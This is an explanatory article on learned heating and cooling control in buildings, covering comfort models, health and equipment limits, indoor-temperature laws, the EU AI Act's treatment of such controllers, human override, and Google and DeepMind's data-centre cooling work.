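# Learned control of heating and cooling in buildings: comfort limits, safety and human override

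## How automatic heating and cooling works, and how comfort is measured

Heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) equipment controls the temperature, humidity and fresh-air supply inside a building. Nearly all of it runs automatically, and for decades it has followed rules that engineers write by hand, such as warming the offices from seven in the morning, blowing air at 13 °C, or stopping the heating when the room reaches 21 °C. Over roughly the past ten years, researchers, building owners and equipment makers have begun to let models trained on data make some of these choices, mostly to save energy. Occupants still expect comfortable rooms, and someone must be able to step in when a room is uncomfortable. How well this works depends a good deal on where the model sits in the chain of control and how comfort is measured.

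### From sensor to valve

*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026), a review of control methods, uses a four-storey teaching building at the British Columbia Institute of Technology in Canada as its reference system. Ten air-handling units condition the building's air. One of them mixes outdoor air with air returning from the rooms, filters it, blows it over a heating coil and a cooling coil, and sends it to seven terminal boxes that serve six classrooms and an office area. A boiler supplies hot water to the heating coil, and an electronic valve controls the flow.

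Sensors in the rooms and ducts send their readings to the building management system (BMS), the computer system that commands the building's equipment. The BMS holds a setpoint, or target value, for each quantity it controls. A local controller compares the reading with the setpoint and adjusts the valve, damper or fan until the two match. Most local controllers use an old, inexpensive method called PID (proportional-integral-derivative), which adds together corrections for the present error, the error accumulated so far and how fast the error is changing. PID only moves the reading toward the setpoint, and choosing the setpoint is a separate task called supervisory control.

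The review lists four places where a learned model can attach to this chain. It can tune the PID loop, replace it, work with a planning controller, or sit above the existing controls and choose setpoints and schedules. Large buildings usually use the last option, which leaves the existing loops and the BMS in place. Room temperatures change slowly, so the model has several minutes between decisions. A cautious owner can start by having the model monitor the building and suggest changes while the BMS runs as before. Practice in homes is more mixed. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) tabulates five residential field trials of learned control, including its own. In two of them the model sent setpoints to a thermostat, and in the other three it switched equipment or moved valves directly.

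### One room under three kinds of control

Suppose an office room loses 100 W for every degree of difference between inside and outside, needs 2 kWh of heat to warm by one degree, and has a 6 kW heater. People arrive at 08:00 and want 21 °C. Ignoring sunshine and body heat, the standard simple model of such a room is

C · dT/dt = (T_out − T) / R + Q

where T is the room temperature, T_out the outdoor temperature, Q the heater's output, C the heat needed per degree (2 kWh) and R the insulation (10 °C per kW). Two nights are enough to separate the methods: a cold one at 1 °C outside and a mild one at 11 °C.

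Under **rule-based control**, engineers write fixed schedules and if-then rules. A typical schedule from the review by Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues holds a zone at 21 °C from 07:00 to 22:00 and lets it fall to about 15.6 °C otherwise. On the cold night, the room falls to 15.6 °C a little after 04:00 and the heater holds it there. The heater goes to full power at 07:00, but the room is only at 17.8 °C by 08:00 and doesn't reach 21 °C until about 09:30. On the mild night, the same rule works fairly well, and the room is at 20 °C by 08:00. Starting the heater at 05:30 would suit the cold morning, but on the mild morning the room would reach 21 °C by about 06:45 and the heater would warm an empty office for more than an hour. Engineers can add more rules to handle such cases one at a time.

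**Model predictive control (MPC)** replaces the schedule with a forecast and a calculation. The controller uses an equation like the one above, with values for C and R fitted to the room. Every quarter of an hour, it uses the measured temperature and the weather forecast to predict the effects of different heating plans over the next several hours, and picks the cheapest plan that gets the room to 21 °C by 08:00. It carries out the first quarter-hour of that plan, then measures and plans again. For this room, the heater would start at about 05:30 on the cold morning and 06:40 on the mild one, without anyone writing a rule for either. The weak point is the equation, because the fitted values can stop matching the room. If a cleaner leaves a window open, for example, R is wrong, and so is the plan until the next measurements correct it.

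In **reinforcement learning (RL)**, training rewards a controller for the results of its actions. The program, usually called an agent, reads the state of the room (indoor temperature, outdoor temperature, the hour), takes an action such as raising the setpoint, and receives a number as its reward. A designer might define the reward as minus the energy used, minus a penalty for each Kelvin-hour of discomfort. A Kelvin-hour is one degree outside the comfort band, the range of indoor temperatures a controller is told to keep, for one hour; the cold morning under the 07:00 rule costs about 2.4 of them if the band starts at 21 °C. The size of the penalty makes the band a soft limit, one that the controller may cross at a price, and a later section takes up what follows from that. Training seeks actions that maximise not the next reward but the discounted sum of all later ones:

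G = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much future rewards count. Heating at 05:30 uses energy immediately, but the benefit comes at 08:00, ten quarter-hours later. With γ = 0.99 that benefit counts for 90% of its value, but with γ = 0.8 it counts for only 11%, and the agent will probably never learn to preheat.

The simplest forms of RL are appealing largely because nobody has to specify C and R. But the agent learns to handle cold mornings by getting some of them wrong, and in an occupied building those mistakes make people uncomfortable. Designers therefore usually train the agent first on a simulator or past records, then allow only modest learning in the building itself. Mulayim and colleagues point out that making a detailed simulator for every building brings back the engineering work that RL was supposed to remove.

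The boundary between model predictive control (MPC) and reinforcement learning (RL) is blurry. Some MPC systems fit their equations to data automatically and keep refitting them. Some RL systems, called model-based, learn an equation for the room and then plan with it. When judging a particular controller, it is more useful to know which parts came from data and whether it keeps changing while people are in the building than whether it is labeled MPC or RL.

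### Six inputs and a predicted vote

All three methods need somebody to state what counts as comfortable. ASHRAE, the professional society of heating and cooling engineers, publishes Standard 55, the American reference on the subject, which defines thermal comfort as the "condition of mind that expresses satisfaction with the thermal environment" (ASHRAE, 2022). No sensor measures this, so engineers estimate it from the physics of the body, which has to keep its core near 37 °C and so must shed heat at about the rate it produces it. *Fundamental Aspects of Thermal Comfort*, a teaching text by Itard and Bluyssen (2004), explains that people feel this flow of heat more than they feel the temperature of the air. The flow depends on six quantities.

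| Input | Unit | Typical values |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | met (58.1 W per m² of body surface) | sitting 1.0; typing 1.2; walking at 5 km/h 2.6 |
| Clothing | clo (0.155 m²K/W of insulation) | light trousers and long-sleeved shirt 0.5; normal office clothing 1.0 |
| Air temperature | °C | 20 in a northern European winter, 24 in summer |
| Mean radiant temperature | °C | average of the walls, windows, floor and ceiling |
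| Air speed | m/s | below 0.15 in the cold season |
| Humidity | % | 30 to 70 |

An ordinary wall thermostat measures one, perhaps two, of the six factors that determine thermal comfort. A controller has to assume values for the rest, and these assumptions have a large effect. According to ASHRAE, an extra 0.1 clo of clothing insulation lowers the comfortable temperature by about 0.8 °C, and an extra 0.1 met of activity lowers it by about 0.5 °C. At that rate, changing from a summer shirt to normal office clothing lowers it by about 4 °C.

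The Danish engineer P. O. Fanger combined the six inputs in 1970 into the predicted mean vote (PMV), an estimate of how a group would rate a room on a seven-point scale: −3 cold, −2 cool, −1 slightly cool, 0 neutral, +1 slightly warm, +2 warm, +3 hot. The model first calculates L, the gap between the heat a body produces and the heat it would lose in that room if skin temperature and sweating were at their comfortable levels for the activity. It then converts the gap into a vote:

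PMV = (0.303 · e^(−0.036·M) + 0.028) · L

M is the metabolic rate and L is the heat imbalance, both in watts per square metre of body surface. For someone typing, an imbalance of about 9.5 W/m², or about 17 W over the whole body, changes the predicted vote by half a point.

A second formula turns the average vote into the predicted percentage dissatisfied (PPD):

PPD = 100 − 95 · e^(−0.03353·PMV⁴ − 0.2179·PMV²)

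At PMV = 0 the exponential equals 1 and PPD is 5%. PPD rises to 10% at ±0.5, 26% at ±1 and 77% at ±2. It never falls below 5% because Fanger fitted the curve to people's votes, which always vary within a room. He counted anyone who voted ±2 or ±3 as dissatisfied because he considered that the point where real discomfort begins.

*A larger statistical basis and a wider application area* (Roelofsen, Jansen and Vink, 2022) reprints a table that shows the scatter. In an experiment at Kansas State University, 1,600 people in identical light clothing sat for three hours in a climate chamber, 80 at each of twenty temperatures from 15.6 to 36.7 °C. Dissatisfaction by Fanger's definition was lowest at 25.6 °C, where 5 of the 80 people (6.3%) were dissatisfied. At that temperature, only 46 voted for the middle of the scale, while 13 felt slightly cool and 16 slightly warm. If those milder votes also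 counted as complaints, at least 40% would have been dissatisfied at every temperature in the table. The 5% figure therefore reflects both how people felt and which votes count as complaints.

Practitioners accept about 10% dissatisfied occupants because lowering that figure further is hard and the target leaves room for other sources of discomfort. ASHRAE reasons that a predicted mean vote (PMV) within ±0.5 leaves 10% dissatisfied with the overall temperature, and that draughts, cold floors, hot ceilings and a warm head with cold ankles may together make another 10% uncomfortable. That gives its goal of 80% satisfied. Some people will be in both groups, so adding the two figures should overestimate the total dissatisfied, at least in theory.

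### What the standards ask for

The current edition of Standard 55, ASHRAE's *Thermal Environmental Conditions for Human Occupancy* (2023), applies to healthy adults who spend at least 15 minutes in a space. It offers two ways to show that a room is satisfactory. The standard method requires −0.5 < PMV < +0.5 and limits local discomfort and how quickly the temperature may change. The limits on temperature change matter for a controller that lets rooms drift. Where occupants do not control the changes, the temperature may move by no more than 1.1 °C in 15 minutes and 2.2 °C in an hour. The example office, heating at full power from 15.6 °C, gains about 2.2 °C in its first hour, so the same preheating after people had arrived would be right at the hourly limit.

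ASHRAE Standard 55 does not prescribe setpoints. The foreword to the 2023 edition rules them out because activity and clothing vary. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues write that the standard recommends 20 °C in winter and 24 °C in summer, a mistake many engineers share. ASHRAE also forbids using the standard to override safety or health requirements, which have their own temperature limits, covered in the next section. Compliance is voluntary unless a government writes the standard into law.

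The other way to comply is the adaptive model, which ties the comfortable indoor temperature to the weather outside:

T_comfort = 0.31 · T_outdoor + 17.8

T_outdoor is the average outdoor temperature over recent days, in °C. The formula gives 20.9 °C when that average is 10 °C, and 25.6 °C when it is 25 °C. ASHRAE's band for 80% satisfaction extends 3.5 °C to either side, considerably wider than the PMV method usually allows. The evidence is 21,000 measurements from around the world, mostly from offices, and the explanation is that people who can open a window and change their clothes get used to the season. *Progress in thermal comfort research over the last twenty years* (de Dear, Akimoto and colleagues, 2013) describes the move from Fanger's physics-based approach towards this view as one of the main shifts in the field.

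ASHRAE allows the adaptive model, with its wide comfort band, only in spaces where occupants control the windows. ASHRAE (2020) relaxed the rule so that such a space may have air conditioning installed, but the cooling must not be running. A learned controller that is cooling an office therefore cannot use the adaptive band to justify keeping the room warmer to save energy.

ISO's *Ergonomics of the thermal environment* (2025), the fourth edition of the international standard ISO 7730, keeps Fanger's model and its two measures, PMV and PPD. It corrects the computer program that calculates them and drops the earlier passages on adaptation. In December 2025, a separate ISO technical report on adaptive comfort was at the ballot stage.

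In a building already in use, the owner can also survey the occupants about their comfort. The old ASHRAE rule required replies from more than 35% of those asked in any group above 45. On 31 August, ASHRAE (2026) replaced it with a sample-size formula, n = 96 / (1 + 95/P), where P is the number of people in the group. A building with 1,000 occupants now needs 88 replies instead of more than 350. The smaller sample has a margin of error of ten percentage points either way, so if a survey finds 80% satisfied, the true share could be anywhere from 70% to 90%.

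### How often the prediction is right

Fanger's curve is based on data from about 1,300 people in climate chambers, most of them students. Cheung, Schiavon and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of the accuracy on PMV*, tested it on real buildings, a harder case, using a database of 107,583 records from more than 50 field studies around the world. Of these records, 56,771 included both a person's vote and the PMV for the conditions at that moment.

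PMV matched the vote 34% of the time, and its average error was one point on the seven-point scale. It was right 43% of the time when it predicted neutral, 11% when it predicted cool, and 7% when it predicted cold, which is worse than picking one of the seven answers at random. In homes, its overall accuracy fell to 25%. Air conditioning made little difference, with 35% correct in air-conditioned buildings and 34% in naturally ventilated ones. About 41% of all votes were neutral, so always predicting "neutral" would have been more accurate than PMV.

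Fanger built PMV to predict the average vote of a group, not one person's answer, so Cheung and colleagues also averaged the votes at each predicted level. The averages followed the line 0.41 × PMV + 0.16, so where the model predicted "warm" (+2), the average person felt only slightly warm. Errors in the inputs must account for some of the gap, since field researchers have to estimate clothing and activity. A building controller has to estimate them too, so its predictions are open to the same errors.

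The model overestimates comfort in neutral conditions and underestimates it in cool ones. Where it predicted a neutral room, a quarter of respondents called the conditions unacceptable, compared with the 5% that PPD predicts. Where it predicted cool or cold, close to three quarters found the conditions acceptable. Cheung and colleagues conclude that PMV pushes buildings towards narrow temperature ranges that waste energy. That seems right, but many of the people who found these conditions acceptable could adjust their clothing or open a window. People in a sealed office may be less tolerant when a computer has just lowered the heating.

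A simple model using air temperature alone predicted the votes in this database better than PMV did, so judging a controller by thermometer readings and Kelvin-hours is not obviously cruder than calculating PMV. With either measure, staying within the band does not establish that the people in the room are comfortable.

**Personal comfort models** address that gap by learning from one person's votes, thermostat changes or use of a desk fan to predict how that person will respond. In the Kansas chamber at 25.6 °C, such a model could in principle tell the 13 people who felt slightly cool from the 16 who felt slightly warm, while PMV gives both groups the same figure. The model needs regular feedback from each person, and it doesn't determine how to set the temperature in a shared room when predictions for two people conflict. Individual equipment, such as a heated chair or a small fan, handles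 those conflicts better. In a second change of August 2026, ASHRAE (2026) added an optional survey question on whether people usually feel colder or hotter than others, partly to find those who would benefit from such equipment.

### Who can overrule the controller

Three parties can influence the temperature of a room. The occupant can turn a thermostat, open a window or complain. The building operator, who runs the plant day to day, can change setpoints in the BMS, take equipment out of automatic mode or switch off the learned controller. The owner decides what the controller is for and how much discomfort to accept for each kilowatt-hour saved. In homes, an electricity utility may take the owner's role if residents have agreed to demand response, which means cutting or shifting their electricity use when the grid is short of power. This is often done by changing the thermostat remotely.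 Much of that remote control follows simple rules and involves no learning, and an occupant who finds the house at 26 °C may be unable to tell whether a rule or a learned controller made the change.

ASHRAE notes that people's sense of control over their surroundings affects how satisfied they are at a given PMV. According to ANSI, the American standards body, designers who claim compliance with Standard 55 have had to document how much control occupants have in each kind of space since the standard's 2020 edition.

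An **override** is a person's action that replaces the automatic decision, such as someone in the example office turning the thermostat up to 22 °C at 08:00. A supervisory controller that writes a new setpoint every 15 minutes could erase that change by 08:15 unless its designers have programmed it to leave manual changes alone. The designers also have to choose how long the change lasts, and whether the controller should learn the person's preference from it or treat it as a temporary disturbance. The override's usefulness depends on these choices, which thermostats seldom show.

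A **fallback** is the simpler controller, usually the old schedule, that takes over when the learned one fails or someone switches it off. Failures don't always come from the learning. Mulayim and colleagues cite a comparison of advanced controllers in a commercial test building where the problem was often broken communication between computers. If the example office loses its connection at 03:00 on the cold morning, the 07:00 schedule takes over, no pipes freeze, and the room is at 17.8 °C when people arrive at 08:00.

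## Limits from health, equipment and law

Health, equipment and law supply most of the hard limits, the bounds a controller may not cross however much it would save. Comfort suits a soft limit, with a penalty for each Kelvin-hour of deviation. An owner might reasonably accept a few mornings a year when an office is still at 17.8 °C at eight o'clock if the controller saves money on the others, but no owner would accept a burst pipe or a case of Legionnaires' disease in return for savings. The division between hard and soft limits is not always clear in practice, because some health limits are based on little evidence and some legal limits are looser than the medical advice.

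### Cold rooms and hot rooms

The usual minimum temperature for a heated home is 18 °C. In its housing guidelines, the World Health Organization (WHO, 2018) strongly recommends keeping homes warm enough to protect residents from cold, and proposes 18 °C as a safe level for countries with temperate or colder climates. Ade (2022), in *How Cold Is Too Cold?*, recounts that WHO had recommended 18 °C in 1987, with 20 to 21 °C for older people's rooms, but that its researchers later could not find the basis for this advice. Newer studies left them only moderately certain that warming a cold house, perhaps to 18 °C, reduces the risk to health.

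Ade concludes that policies built around the 18 °C figure cause vulnerable people needless distress. The criticism of the number is fair, but there is good evidence that warming cold homes improves health, even though the temperature at which harm begins is uncertain. A controller needs some figure, and 18 °C is defensible provided nobody treats it as a sharp boundary between dangerous and safe temperatures.

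Public Health England's *Minimum home temperature* largely agrees with the WHO review, but this is not independent confirmation, because WHO started from the agency's 2014 evidence review. The groups most at risk from cold are older people, children and people with chronic illness, especially of the heart and lungs. Cold narrows the blood vessels near the skin and raises blood pressure, which is dangerous for people with weak hearts. Public Health England adds that older people may not always notice the cold, because of changes that come with ageing. An override protects only people who notice that something is wrong, so it is less reliable for older people, even though they are among those most at risk.

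Children may need more than 18 °C, but British health advice is to keep a sleeping baby's room at 16 to 20 °C, because overheating raises the risk of sudden infant death. The 1987 figure for older people starts at 20 °C, the top of that range. A flat that houses a newborn and an older person therefore needs different temperatures in different rooms, which a single hallway thermostat can't provide.

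There is no agreed maximum indoor temperature for health. For its review, WHO chose a cut-off of 24 °C because an earlier working group had found no demonstrable risk to healthy, sedentary people between 18 and 24 °C. That finding doesn't show that 25 °C harms anyone. The reviewers looked for effects on deaths, heatstroke, dehydration and hospital admissions, and WHO added an analysis of indirect evidence. Direct evidence is hard to collect because researchers usually know the outdoor temperature on the day someone died but seldom the temperature of the room.

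Coroners in British Columbia, Canada, counted 619 heat-related deaths from the heatwave of June 2021, 98% of them indoors. Two-thirds of the dead were 70 or older, and more than half lived alone. When a utility lets a house warm up during a heatwave to relieve the grid, it brings the indoor temperature closer to a health limit that nobody has established, in the weather when that limit matters most.

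### Fresh air and damp

An energy-saving controller can easily cut outdoor air, because doing so doesn't change the thermostat reading. ASHRAE's ventilation standard, 62.1, requires 2.5 litres of outdoor air per second for each person in an office, plus 0.3 litres per second for each square metre of floor. At five people per 100 m², that is 8.5 litres per second per person.

Ten people at that density need 85 litres of outdoor air per second. Warming that air from 1 °C to 21 °C takes about 2 kW, as much as all the example office's other heat losses that morning combined. Closing the outdoor damper would therefore halve the heating load, and the room would still score perfectly on temperature and PMV.

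When a room gets 8.5 litres of outdoor air per second per person, carbon dioxide settles at about 600 parts per million above the outdoor level. At a quarter of that flow, it settles at about 2,400 above. Neither concentration is poisonous, but stale air carries more of the viruses people breathe out and more fumes from carpets and furniture. A carbon dioxide sensor gives a controller some justification for cutting the airflow in a half-empty room, but it doesn't detect the fumes, so the standard bases part of the required airflow on floor area.

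Humidity sets a second limit, which a thermostat doesn't measure. A cooling coil dries air by chilling it until water condenses out. Air that leaves the coil saturated at 13 °C has a relative humidity of about 50% once it has warmed to 24 °C in the room. Raising the supply air to 17 °C saves chiller power but raises the room's relative humidity to about 65%, before counting the moisture that people add. In winter, mould can grow on cold surfaces, typically in an outside corner or behind a wardrobe. It doesn't need liquid water and can grow where the relative humidity at the surface stays above about 80% for days or weeks. Asthma and other breathing problems are more common in damp and mouldy homes.

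### Pipes, tanks and compressors

The example office holds its heat fairly well, but if the heating fails at 21 °C when it is −10 °C outside, the room would cool to 5 °C in about 14 and a half hours and to freezing in about 23, according to the equation from the previous section. If the heating failed at six on a Friday evening, the room would reach 5 °C by half past eight on Saturday morning, with nobody due until Monday. Pipes in an outside wall would freeze before the middle of the room did.

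Frost protection should not depend on the learned controller or on the network that carries its commands. Many boilers have a separate frost thermostat that starts them at about 5 °C regardless of the schedule. Air-handling units usually have a freeze switch that stops the fan and shuts the outdoor damper when the air at the coil falls to 3 or 4 °C.

Storing hot water at a lower temperature saves energy but can let *Legionella*, the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease, multiply. It does so between about 20 and 45 °C. In laboratory tests, killing nine-tenths of the bacteria took about two minutes at 60 °C and between 80 minutes and two hours at 50 °C. Common guidance is therefore to store hot water at 60 °C or above and keep it at 50 °C or more on the way to the taps.

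New York landlords must supply hot water all year at no less than 120 °F (49 °C), according to the attorney Eileen O'Toole (2025). A controller that used 49 °C as its storage target would obey that rule, but Legionella bacteria survive for hours at that temperature. Storing water at 60 °C and mixing in cold water near the tap meets the legal minimum, kills the bacteria and avoids scalding, which takes only seconds at 60 °C. Many domestic heat pumps store cooler water and run a hot cycle about once a week to kill bacteria. An agent penalized for energy use but not rewarded for killing bacteria would learn to skip that cycle.

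Cooling towers, which reject a building's heat by evaporating water, release droplets into the street and run at temperatures where Legionella can grow. In the summer of 2025, an outbreak of Legionnaires' disease in Central Harlem that investigators traced to cooling towers infected 114 people and killed seven. The main protection is disinfectant, which depends on water circulating through the tower. A plant controller can therefore remove that protection if it leaves a tower idle for two weeks because another one is more efficient.

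Compressors can be switched on and off only so often. At each start, the motor draws several times its normal current and some lubricating oil is pushed into the refrigerant pipes, where it takes minutes of running to return. Manufacturers therefore specify a minimum running time and a minimum off time. For a home air conditioner or heat pump, three to ten minutes on and about five minutes off are typical. For a large chiller, the machine that cools water for a whole building, 20 or 30 minutes between starts is common. An agent that could switch a compressor every five minutes might command 144 starts a day, and a reward based only on energy and comfort gives it no reason to avoid them.

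The machine's own controls normally block the compressor from starting too soon, which protects it but can corrupt the training data. If the log records the command instead of what the machine did, the model trains on hours in which the compressor is marked as running but cooled nothing.

### Laws that fix the temperature indoors

New York City requires landlords to maintain a minimum indoor temperature that depends on the time of day and the weather. According to the City of New York's *Heat and Hot Water*, from 1 October to 31 May rooms must be at least 68 °F (20 °C) between 6 am and 10 pm whenever it is below 55 °F (12.8 °C) outside, and at least 62 °F (16.7 °C) between 10 pm and 6 am whatever the weather. O'Toole notes that the city's housing department can fine owners who fail to correct a problem, and can hire contractors itself to restore the heat.

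Rules on maximum indoor temperatures are rarer. In Phoenix, Arizona, the city code requires landlords to provide cooling that can hold a rented home at 82 °F (27.8 °C) or below if it has air conditioning, and at 86 °F (30 °C) or below if it has an evaporative cooler. These limits apply to what the equipment can do, so a tenant with a thermostat may still choose 84 °F to save money, and a controller acting on the tenant's instructions could do the same. A controller acting for the landlord or a utility would have much less justification for doing so.

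California's indoor heat rule for workplaces, in force since July 2024, sets two thresholds rather than a single maximum. At 82 °F (27.8 °C), employers must provide water, a cooler area where workers can recover, and training. At 87 °F (30.6 °C), they must also reduce workers' exposure to heat, first by cooling or ventilation where feasible, then by changing the work, then with protective equipment. The higher threshold drops to 82 °F where workers wear clothing that traps heat or work near strong sources of radiant heat.

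The 87 °F threshold applies to the higher of the air temperature and the heat index, which combines temperature and humidity. At 84 °F and 60% humidity, the heat index is about 88 °F. A warehouse controller that measured only air temperature could therefore let the building exceed the legal threshold during a power shortage without recording a problem.

### Three controllers under the EU AI Act

Those three rules apply equally whether a caretaker, a timer or a neural network chose the temperature. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, applies only to AI and puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. A system can be high-risk in two ways. Under Annex I, it is high-risk if it is a product that EU safety law already covers, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent conformity assessment. Under Annex III, it is high-risk if it serves one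 of a list of sensitive uses, including the supply of heating.

The Annex III entry for heating, like most of the Annex I route, depends on the term "safety component", which means a component that serves a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, tightened the definition because the old one risked covering more systems than their dangers justified. The new articles, reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exclude systems that serve only non-safety purposes, such as performance optimisation or convenience, unless their failure would endanger health and safety, whatever the maker intended.

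The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) shows most clearly how this applies to heating. The Commission published the draft in May, two months before the amendment. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The compliance company Secure Privacy reported in *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

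Annex III of the EU AI Act does not cover a home thermostat that learns a household's routine, because the European Commission reads "supply of heating" as district heating and cooling. Annex I could apply in principle, since a wireless thermostat falls under EU radio equipment law. However, the Commission does not consider an ordinary learning thermostat a safety component, because its failure would cause only discomfort or higher bills.

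Under a footnote in the draft, some thermostats could qualify, depending on their design and foreseeable use, particularly around children and vulnerable people. That exception may be wider than the Commission intends. A thermostat that fails with the heating off in January, in the home of an 85-year-old who doesn't feel the cold, is a danger to health under the WHO guidance. It would probably still stay out of the high-risk class, because radio equipment law lets manufacturers assess electrical and health safety themselves. An AI that adjusts combustion in a household gas appliance is a clearer candidate, since the wrong mixture of gas and air can produce carbon monoxide.

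An AI that sets temperatures in an office is not high-risk under Annex III of the EU AI Act, because an office building does not supply heating as a public service and the annex's employment entries cover hiring and managing staff. The system would come under those entries if it reported who was at their desk and managers used the reports to judge performance. If it used a camera to infer from people's faces whether they were annoyed, it would be doing emotion recognition, which the Act largely bans at work.

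The legal status of a learned controller also depends on what it does in the plant room. The Commission counts an AI that predicts runaway pressure and triggers a shutdown as a safety component. An owner who leaves the pressure cut-outs to conventional controls and lets the learned model choose only setpoints has a simpler legal position and a safer building.

The controller in a district heating network comes closest to being high-risk under Annex III. These networks pump hot water from a central plant to many buildings, and a learned controller might set the water temperature, since cooler water loses less heat on the way. The controller is high-risk if a national government has named the operator a critical entity under a 2022 EU directive and the AI is a safety component. For infrastructure, the Commission's draft requires a safety component to directly protect the network's physical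 integrity, and excludes systems that only improve efficiency. On that reading, an AI that shuts down a pump when it detects abnormal pressure is high-risk, but one that lowers the water temperature to save fuel is not.

This is hard to reconcile with the amended Act, which counts any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. If the network's water fell far below 60 °C in January, thousands of flats would get cold and their hot-water tanks could no longer reach the temperature that controls *Legionella*. The operator's best answer is an independent control that holds a minimum water temperature whatever the AI chooses, since the Commission suggests taking backup systems into account. Having an engineer approve every change would not help in the same way, because the Commission says explicitly that human involvement doesn't by itself take a listed use out of the high-risk class.

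### What Article 14 requires, and from when

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition as of 27 July 2026, requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. The oversight measures must match the risk and the system's autonomy. The provider may build them into the system or specify them for the deployer, here the heating company, to carry out.

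The staff in charge must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, spot abnormal behaviour, and interpret its output correctly. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. They must be free to ignore or reverse any decision, and to stop the system "in a safe state".

A stop button for an AI-controlled heating network should switch it to a fallback rather than shut off the pumps, which would cause an emergency in January. The fallback would most likely be the old rule that ties water temperature to the weather, and somebody has to test that it still works after two winters without use. The other oversight duties are hard to meet when the AI makes a small change every few minutes and is nearly always right, because an operator who has approved ten thousand sensible changes will probably not examine the next one closely.

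These powers belong to the people the heating company assigns to oversight. Article 14 gives tenants none of them, and a tenant with lukewarm radiators can only call the usual complaint line. Laws that require an override on the thermostat itself are a separate matter, discussed with the disputes in Texas and Colorado.

None of this applies yet. The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the July amendment moved them to 2 December 2027. The date for Annex I products moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Legislators gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one standard as published, on quality management.

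According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, infrastructure AI in use before December 2027 is exempt from the duties unless its design changes significantly, though systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The amendment does not settle whether retraining a controller every summer counts as a significant change. This is the most important detail for learned controllers, including any that an operator plans to install in 2027.

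### A night at 17 °C

These limits can diverge widely. Suppose a New York landlord's controller lets an 82-year-old tenant's flat cool to 17 °C after ten at night, when it is 1 °C outside. Suppose also that the flat loses and stores heat like the example office and has the same 6 kW heater.

The 17 °C night setback is legal because the city's night minimum is 16.7 °C, but the margin is smaller than the error of many thermostats. Meeting the rule is harder at 6 am, when the minimum rises to 20 °C. Warming the flat from 17 °C takes about an hour and 25 minutes, so the controller has to start at 4:35. A fixed schedule that switched the heating on at 6 am would leave the flat below the legal minimum until nearly 7:30.

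The setback to 17 °C fails on health grounds. Public Health England advises that keeping a home at 18 °C overnight may benefit people aged 65 and over, and the WHO's 1987 figure for older people's rooms was 20 to 21 °C. A healthy 30-year-old under a good duvet would probably come to no harm. The lower limit in the Indiana house described later was also 17 °C.

Mould is less of a concern. If the air holds as much moisture as it did at 20 °C and 50% humidity, the humidity in a cold outside corner rises from about 72% to 82% when the flat cools to 17 °C. This exceeds the 80% threshold, but the flat spends only about three hours at 17 °C before the heating restarts, and mould needs much longer to grow. Mould could be a risk in a flat held at 17 °C all day through a damp winter.

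Lowering the floor from 18 °C to 17 °C saves the landlord only about 0.4 kWh of heat a night, worth a few cents. It also adds about 4 kelvin-hours below 18 °C, which a soft limit would penalize equally for a young tenant and an old one. The AI Act does not protect the older tenant here, since this controller is not high-risk. If the control is in the basement, the tenant cannot turn up the heat, and even with a thermostat in the flat, an older tenant may not feel cold enough to try. Raising the floor to 18 °C solves most of the problem at almost no cost, but no sensor in the flat measures age, so somebody has to tell the controller who lives there.

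## Google and Trane: learned control of large cooling plants

A learned model in a large cooling plant affects occupants less directly than the landlord's controller in the New York flat. It sets the water temperature and how hard the pumps and fans run, and other controls use the cold water to cool the rooms. Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind, developed this kind of control in data centres, where nearly all the heat comes from computers. They then worked with Trane, a maker of cooling equipment and building management systems, to adapt it for a university campus and for a building with shops, flats and a clinic.

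A large cooling plant moves heat through two loops of water. One loop carries chilled water through the building, where it picks up heat from the air. The chiller moves that heat into the other loop, the condenser water, and outdoor cooling towers remove it by evaporation. Running the tower fans faster uses more electricity, but it makes the condenser water colder, so the chiller needs less power to move heat into it. The best balance depends on the weather, the humidity and the amount of heat in the building, but hand-written rules often use one compromise for all conditions.

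### Recommendations that took too much work

The programme began in 2014 as a side project by Jim Gao, an engineer on Google's data centre team. Google's *Better data centers through machine learning* describes how he trained neural networks on the plants' operating data, using time the company lets staff spend outside their official jobs. The networks modelled power usage effectiveness (PUE), a building's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. A PUE of 1.1 means that cooling, electrical losses and everything else add 10% to the computers' consumption.

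*DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes the system that grew out of this. The developers trained an ensemble, a group of neural networks that all predict the same quantity, on past readings from thousands of sensors to forecast future PUE. Two more ensembles forecast the temperature and pressure in the data centre over the next hour so that the system could avoid settings that would break an operating limit. Operators vetted the recommendations and made the changes themselves. In a live test, the system cut the energy used for cooling by 40%.

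That number became famous on rather thin public evidence. Evans and Gao write "up to 40 percent" near the top of their post and "consistently" 40% further down. Their graph shows one typical day of testing, on which PUE fell when the recommendations were turned on and jumped back when they were turned off. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports that Lazic and colleagues criticised the claim in 2018 for its lack of peer review and reproducibility. They also reported a 17.9% cost reduction at Google's data centres from model predictive control (MPC), which plans ahead with a model of the plant. This smaller figure is much better documented, but it comes from a different method.

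Even if the 40% cut in cooling energy is accurate, it is a small part of a data centre's electricity use. Evans and Gao put the cut in total overhead at 15%, because overhead also includes electrical losses. Google's average PUE in 2025 was 1.09, according to its *Driving sustainable innovation for society*. A data centre that reached 1.09 by cutting its overhead 15% would have started at about 1.106, and its total electricity use would have fallen by about 1.4%.

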